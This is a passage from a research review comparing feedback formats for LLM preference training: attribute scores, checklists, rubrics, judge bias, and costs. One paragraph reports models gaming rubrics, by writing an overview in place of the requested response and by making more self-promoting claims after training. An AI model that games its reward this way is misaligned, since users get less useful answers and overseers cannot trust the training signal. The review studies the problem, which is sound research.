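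| Run | Label | Pairs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated overall | Average of four overall scores | All | DPO |
| More pairs | One overall score | Four times as many | DPO |
| Attribute average | Average of four attribute scores | All | DPO |
| Large total gap | Average of four attribute scores | The 30% with the largest gap in the average | DPO |
| Attribute selection | Average of four attribute scores | 30% selected using the separate scores | DPO |
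| Separate loss | Four attribute scores | All | MODPO with equal weights |

If "attribute average" beat "repeated overall", asking about attributes would have produced better labels. If it also beat "more pairs", those labels would be worth their cost. If "attribute selection" beat "large total gap", that would show that the separate scores help to choose pairs. If "separate loss" beat "attribute average", that would show that using the separate scores in the loss helps too. The weights are the same throughout, so in theory the separate loss should bring little or no gain unless it recovers the size of the weighted gap better than a binary label does. DPO with a margin equal to that gap would be a useful extra check.

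Nobody seems to have run the whole experiment, but researchers have isolated some of its parts. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats pair selection as a separate problem because it assumes that extra responses are cheap to generate and human labels are expensive. *RubricOpt* (2026) keeps the pairs, labels and loss fixed and changes only the written rubric that accompanies each pair.

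### Attribute averages against overall scores

The best-known comparison of the two kinds of label is in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* by Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024). They trained Tülu 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model, on two versions of UltraFeedback with 60,908 pairs each. One version ranked responses by GPT-4's overall score and the other by the mean of its four attribute scores.

| Benchmark category | Starting model | Overall score | Mean of four attributes |
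|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 55.4 | 55.6 | 55.3 |
| Reasoning | 47.8 | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Coding | 45.1 | 46.5 | 45.9 |
| Truthfulness | 56.6 | 67.6 | 69.3 |
| Safety | 91.8 | 92.1 | 91.9 |
| Instruction following | 44.2 | 51.1 | 52.8 |
| Average | 56.8 | 60.3 | 61.0 |

The attribute mean led by 0.7 points, which is small compared with the 3.5 points that DPO gained with the overall score. Replacing DPO with PPO while keeping the attribute means added another 1.2 points. The paper gives one result for each version, so the 0.7-point lead could easily be variation between training runs.

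Ivison and colleagues claim more broadly that datasets built from attribute averages tend to beat those with only overall judgements. They point out that 9,270 pairs from HelpSteer did about as well as 158,530 from HH-RLHF (58.0 and 58.1), but those datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and annotators. They also trained on subsets of UltraFeedback whose responses came from strong, middling or weak models, found little difference, and inferred that attribute annotation matters more than the quality of the responses. However, all three subsets used attribute means, so the experiment doesn't show how other labels would have performed.

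Some of UltraFeedback's overall scores were also wrong. Argilla, a company that makes data annotation tools, found responses with the top overall score of 10 whose written critiques were highly negative. It narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples. Training on pairs built from the overall scores may therefore teach the model to prefer some very bad responses, which would make attribute averages look better by comparison.

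It is unclear how much these errors matter. Two thousand examples are about 3% of the prompts, but DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model gets wrong, so a few bad labels can have a disproportionate effect. However, Argilla found that switching to attribute means changed the chosen response for about half of the prompts, and the known errors can account for only about one in sixteen of those changes. Most of the rest must come from ties, noise or real differences between the two kinds of score. The two versions of the dataset therefore contain different pairs, so comparing them mixes the effects of label accuracy and pair selection.

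Argilla trained Notus with the recipe of an existing model, Zephyr, but used the attribute means instead of the overall scores. Notus won 91.4% of comparisons on the original AlpacaEval and Zephyr won 90.6%, a difference of about seven prompts. On MT-Bench, Notus scored slightly lower, 7.30 against 7.34. Argilla explicitly left open which labels would work better once the errors were fixed.

Ivison and colleagues used a later Argilla release, which they describe as manually cleaned, but they don't say whether the cleaning covered the wrong overall scores. The same doubt applies to the two-point advantage that Zhang and colleagues found for attribute means on AlpacaEval. Removing the affected prompts from both versions and training again would be a simple check. HelpSteer2 doesn't have this problem, and reward models trained on its helpfulness scores alone did slightly better than those trained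 on all five attributes.

### Checklists written for each prompt

Fixed attributes may be too general to help much. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) instead has a language model write a list of requirements for each prompt, such as "Is the generated text in Spanish?" The method then builds its training pairs in four steps:

1. Sample two responses from the model that will be trained.
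2. Have a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model score each response from 0 to 100 on every requirement, 25 times, and average the results. If a program can check a requirement exactly, average in its verdict as well.
3. Keep the 40% of pairs with the largest gap on any single requirement.
4. Combine the scores into a weighted average, mark the response with the higher average as chosen, and train with ordinary DPO.

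This study is unusually informative because of its baselines. In one, the same Qwen judge gave each response 25 overall scores without a checklist. In another, it scored each response on UltraFeedback's four attributes and averaged the scores. Two others used the existing reward models Skywork and ArmoRM. Every baseline trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on responses to prompts from the same collection of real conversations.

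| Source of the labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 75.0 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Judge, overall score | 73.0 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Judge, four fixed attributes | 71.5 | 80.0 | 72.6 | 47.9 | 38.7 |
| Judge, checklist | 77.3 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |
| ArmoRM | 73.8 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
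| Skywork | 75.8 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |

The checklist run was the only one to improve on the starting model in every column. It also beat the run that used the same judge's overall score in every column, by 3.7 to 8.0 points. Repeated sampling can't explain the gap, because the overall score was also an average of 25 samples. In one example, the judge without a checklist gave 100 to both a correct Spanish translation and a string of garbled fragments in several scripts. With the checklist, it gave them 95 and 0.

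The advantage is much less clear on general conversation. Skywork, which produces a single overall score, did best on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, and the four fixed attributes also beat the checklist on AlpacaEval. The checklist did best on IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench, which test whether a response meets detailed requirements. Training on checklists resembles those tests, so it is unsurprising that it helped there.

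Some of the smaller differences may not be reliable. The paper reports moderate variation between trained models on IFEval. Its FollowBench scores for the four-attribute run also look wrong, since the five difficulty levels average 70.1 rather than the stated 72.6, and three of them are identical to those for the run with overall scores.

The gains probably don't come mainly from more accurate labels. On RewardBench, checklist scores identified the preferred response less often than Skywork did, with 80.7% against 89.9% on difficult conversations and 71.4% against 93.0% on safety. The way pairs were selected may have contributed, because selecting by a large gap on one requirement can include pairs whose overall scores are close, while the reward-model runs selected pairs by the gap in overall score. A checklist run that used the overall gap would show how much selection matters, but the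 paper doesn't report one. The study also doesn't test optimising for each requirement separately, because DPO received only one label per pair.

The quality of the requirements also mattered. The main method gives the checklist writer responses of varying quality and asks for every way they could fail. When the writer was given only the prompt, the FollowBench score fell from 75.3 to 72.8 and the IFEval score from 77.3 to 74.3, slightly below the starting model. When training started from Qwen's base model, which hadn't yet learned to follow instructions, DPO with checklists scored 51.7 on FollowBench, compared with 55.8 for imitating responses from the conversation data.

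Checklists also take a lot of compute. Scoring the responses took 92 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, about 30 times as long as the DPO run. Using five samples per requirement instead of 25 cut this to 40 hours and kept much of the benefit. The judge without a checklist answered one question per response instead of several, so even this comparison doesn't match the compute used for labelling.

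### Rubrics for selecting pairs

Later work on rubrics (checklists with weights or graded scores) mostly uses them in the same way. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, notes that rubrics enter preference optimisation indirectly, through how pairs are constructed and selected. It identifies an experiment on models that answer questions about images as the clearest evidence that selecting pairs is decisive.

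In that experiment, *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) sampled responses from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and compared two ways of choosing pairs. Outcome-based filtering used a coarse signal, such as whether the final answer was right. The rubric version required the chosen response to meet nearly all the essential criteria, the rejected one to have a definite fault, and their total scores to differ by a minimum amount.

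| Selection of pairs | Diagrams (AI2D) | Charts (ChartQA) | Reasoning (M3CoT) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 84.1 | 82.3 | 77.0 | 81.1 |
| By outcome | 78.5 | 75.5 | 73.5 | 75.8 |
| By rubric | 86.0 | 83.0 | 79.1 | 82.7 |

The model trained with the rubric filter scored nearly seven points higher than the one trained with the outcome filter, but only 1.6 points higher than the starting model. Most of the gap arose because the outcome filter made the model worse, which a better-tuned baseline might have avoided. The rubrics also contained reference answers written by stronger models, so they added new knowledge as well as structure. They made the judge more accurate too, raising its average on five tests of preference judgement from 71.7% to 74.8%. The improvement could therefore come from better labels, better pairs or both.

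A model can also learn to satisfy a rubric without improving. In early work on the checklist method, the model sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, so every checklist now requires the response to address the request directly. DPO may be less vulnerable to this problem than online reinforcement learning. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) builds DPO pairs from the best and worst of eight responses, and counts self-promoting claims in the trained models' responses. On one benchmark, the count was 14 before training and 17 or 24 after DPO, depending on the version of the rubric judge. Reinforcement learning gave similar counts with the same judges, 20 and 25, but 228 with another rubric-based reward model.

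### Judges that share the labels' biases

GPT-4 wrote UltraFeedback's labels, and a GPT-4 model usually judges AlpacaEval. When researchers compare two kinds of GPT-4 label, the preferences shared by labeller and judge affect both results, but not necessarily equally. If attribute scores capture GPT-4's preferences more faithfully than an overall score does, they will raise the win rate whether or not people share those preferences. Breaking the evaluation into yes-or-no criteria may not remove the problem. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that LLM judges favour their own outputs in both comparisons and numerical scoring, and that researchers hadn't systematically studied whether they do so with rubrics.

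Which model counts as better also depends on the judge. *Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 UltraFeedback pairs with three scorers. Two general reward models agreed with the dataset's chosen response in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, but a scorer trained on safety judgements agreed in only 45.2%. So a change that makes labels more accurate according to a general judge could make them slightly less accurate according to a safety judge.

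Length and formatting can bias preference data even when people supply the labels. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) trained models on MultiPref, whose annotators tend to prefer responses that are longer or use Markdown formatting. DPO lengthened the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by an average of 68 tokens, and those of a much smaller Qwen model by 96.

Their method adds the annotators' estimated bias to the implicit reward difference d:

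loss = −log σ( d + b ), where b = θ · (attribute of the chosen response − attribute of the rejected one)

For length, the attribute is 1 if a response is at least 1.5 times as long as the other, and 0 otherwise. θ is fitted along with the model, either as one number for everyone or as a shared average plus a deviation for each annotator. With θ at 0.8, close to the learned value on the smaller model, a pair starts training with a weight of 0.31 if the annotator chose the much longer response and 0.69 if they chose the much shorter one, so choices that the bias can explain affect the model less. This weighting removed about half of the added length.

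Ferrara and colleagues also introduced a known bias by signing responses with names and simulating annotators who favoured some of the names. DPO raised the probability of a woman's name from 50% to 96% in the smaller model, while BA-DPO kept it at about 55%. But the researchers prove that choices alone can't show whether all annotators share a bias towards an attribute or whether the attribute really makes responses better, so the developer has to decide how much of the effect to remove. Separate scores for correctness might help, unless a halo effect biases them in the same way.

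The most important result for comparing feedback formats is that, on the Llama model, the reward model that graded the answers ranked the training methods almost exactly by answer length. A new kind of label could therefore appear to improve quality only because it favours longer answers. Correcting for length alone isn't always enough. One older length correction, at its published strength, shortened answers drastically but raised the use of Markdown from 58% to 70%. To check for formatting effects, Ferrara and colleagues stripped the markup from every answer before scoring it.

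They also trained each configuration three times, which shows roughly how much results vary between runs. On the Llama model, the 95% interval for the judge's score was ±0.1 for DPO but ±0.5 for another method, which is about as large as most differences between methods. Many comparisons in this field rest on one run of a model with fewer than 15 billion parameters, so small gains may not recur, and larger models may respond differently.

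### Is a single score the wrong target?

A critic could object that these comparisons don't fully test richer feedback, because nearly all of them compress it into one label before training. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) argue in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* that a single score is unsuitable for representing quality in open-ended tasks. They say that a model optimising such a score concentrates on whichever quality affects the score most and neglects the rest.

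Their method, GPRL, is a form of online reinforcement learning rather than DPO. It starts with a preference model that compares responses along three axes, which it learns from data without being told what they mean. For each prompt, the language model writes eight responses. GPRL calculates how far each response beats the others on each axis, rescales the results so that every axis has the same spread, and adds them up using weights that depend on the prompt:

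advantage of response i = Σ_l λ_l · ( s_il − mean_l ) / sd_l

Here s_il is the score of response i on axis l, the mean and standard deviation are taken over the eight responses, and λ_l is the axis's weight. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 on an axis for detail and 1 on an axis for accuracy, and both weights are 1. A response that is 10 points above average for detail and 2 below for accuracy has a raw total of +8 but a rescaled total of −1. During training, a controller also reduces the weight of any axis that starts to account for too much of the variation.

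The theoretical case for richer feedback is weaker than it sounds. Umer and colleagues prove that GPRL rejects a response that exploits one axis if its weighted losses on the other axes outweigh its gain, but a single score equal to the same weighted sum would reject it under the same condition. Their proof contrasts GPRL with a scalar reward that already prefers the exploitative response. GPRL's actual contribution is that its rescaling and controller adjust the weights during training, based on the current responses.

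The experiments are more persuasive. Umer and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model and a three-axis preference model on the same dataset, then used each to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with several methods. SPPO and GPO repeatedly generate responses, estimate how they score against each other, and fit the language model to those scores. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, where DPO scored 40.3%.

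| Training method | One score | Three axes |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 42.6% | 39.5% |
| GPO | 40.4% | 39.0% |
| Online reinforcement learning (GRPO with one score, GPRL with three axes) | 41.9% | 56.5% |

The three-axis model lowered the win rate and made answers much longer under SPPO and GPO, which combine its output into one number without rescaling the axes. It helped only when the training method kept the axes separate. GPRL scored 44.2% with a single axis, so the additional axes added about 12 points. That 12-point gain includes the effect of the controller, which added 3.7 points with three axes and has nothing to rebalance with only one.

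The comparison between GPRL and GRPO is less fair than it looks, because the researchers report both at the third epoch and GRPO had peaked before then. A developer would have stopped training GRPO earlier. GPRL's advantage was also much smaller on WildBench, a set of real user requests, where it scored 38.0 and the best baseline scored 37.1. All of the results come from one starting model and one preference dataset.

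GPRL provides some of the best evidence for optimising several qualities separately. It provides no evidence for asking annotators about each quality, because both preference models learned from the same choices between responses. If the result holds up, developers may be able to get much of the benefit of separate optimisation from ordinary labels. The result also doesn't show whether DPO, which trains on a fixed set of pairs, would benefit in the same way.

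### What the same money buys in simple labels

The practical argument for simple labels is that a developer can afford more of them. No study seems to match budgets while varying how much annotators record, but Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, show how such a study could work. They spent equal amounts on human and model-generated preference data, then trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on each, using supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They trained every configuration twice and had a model from a different family judge the results.

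They estimate that a human-labelled example costs $1.30. A synthetic example, including the conversation, both responses and 32 votes by a judge model, cost about one cent for general helpfulness and two cents for summaries. The synthetic data was at least as good as the human data at every matched budget. Most of its improvement came within the first few hundred dollars, after which adding more data had little effect or made the model worse. Human data became competitive on helpfulness only at $13,000, and never did on summaries.

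The experiment compares sources of data, not forms of feedback, and the prompts and responses changed along with the labels. But its cost curves suggest when richer labels would be worth buying. With a model as annotator, a thousand dollars buys more simple labels than the training run can use. Scoring extra attributes would then mean giving up few usable labels, so even a small benefit could justify the expense.

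With human annotators, having fewer labelled pairs may matter much more. On summaries, the Qwen model's win rate rose from 31% with 3,000 human-labelled pairs to 42% with 6,000. If richer labels cost twice as much, a budget of $7,800 would buy 3,000 pairs instead of 6,000, and the extra detail would have to make up the 11-point difference. Some richer formats cost less. If asking annotators to state an amount of money adds 10% to the cost, the top of the range in Whitfill and Slocum's study, the same budget would buy about 5,450 pairs.

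More labels don't always help either. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to its initial dataset hardly improved its reward models, while adding curated pairs improved them steadily. Human annotation cost between 10 and 70 cents and took from ten seconds to five minutes per pair. The reward models learned only which response was better, but the curation also used descriptions of the qualities that mattered for each pair. Their success with simple labels may therefore depend partly on more detailed judgements made before training.
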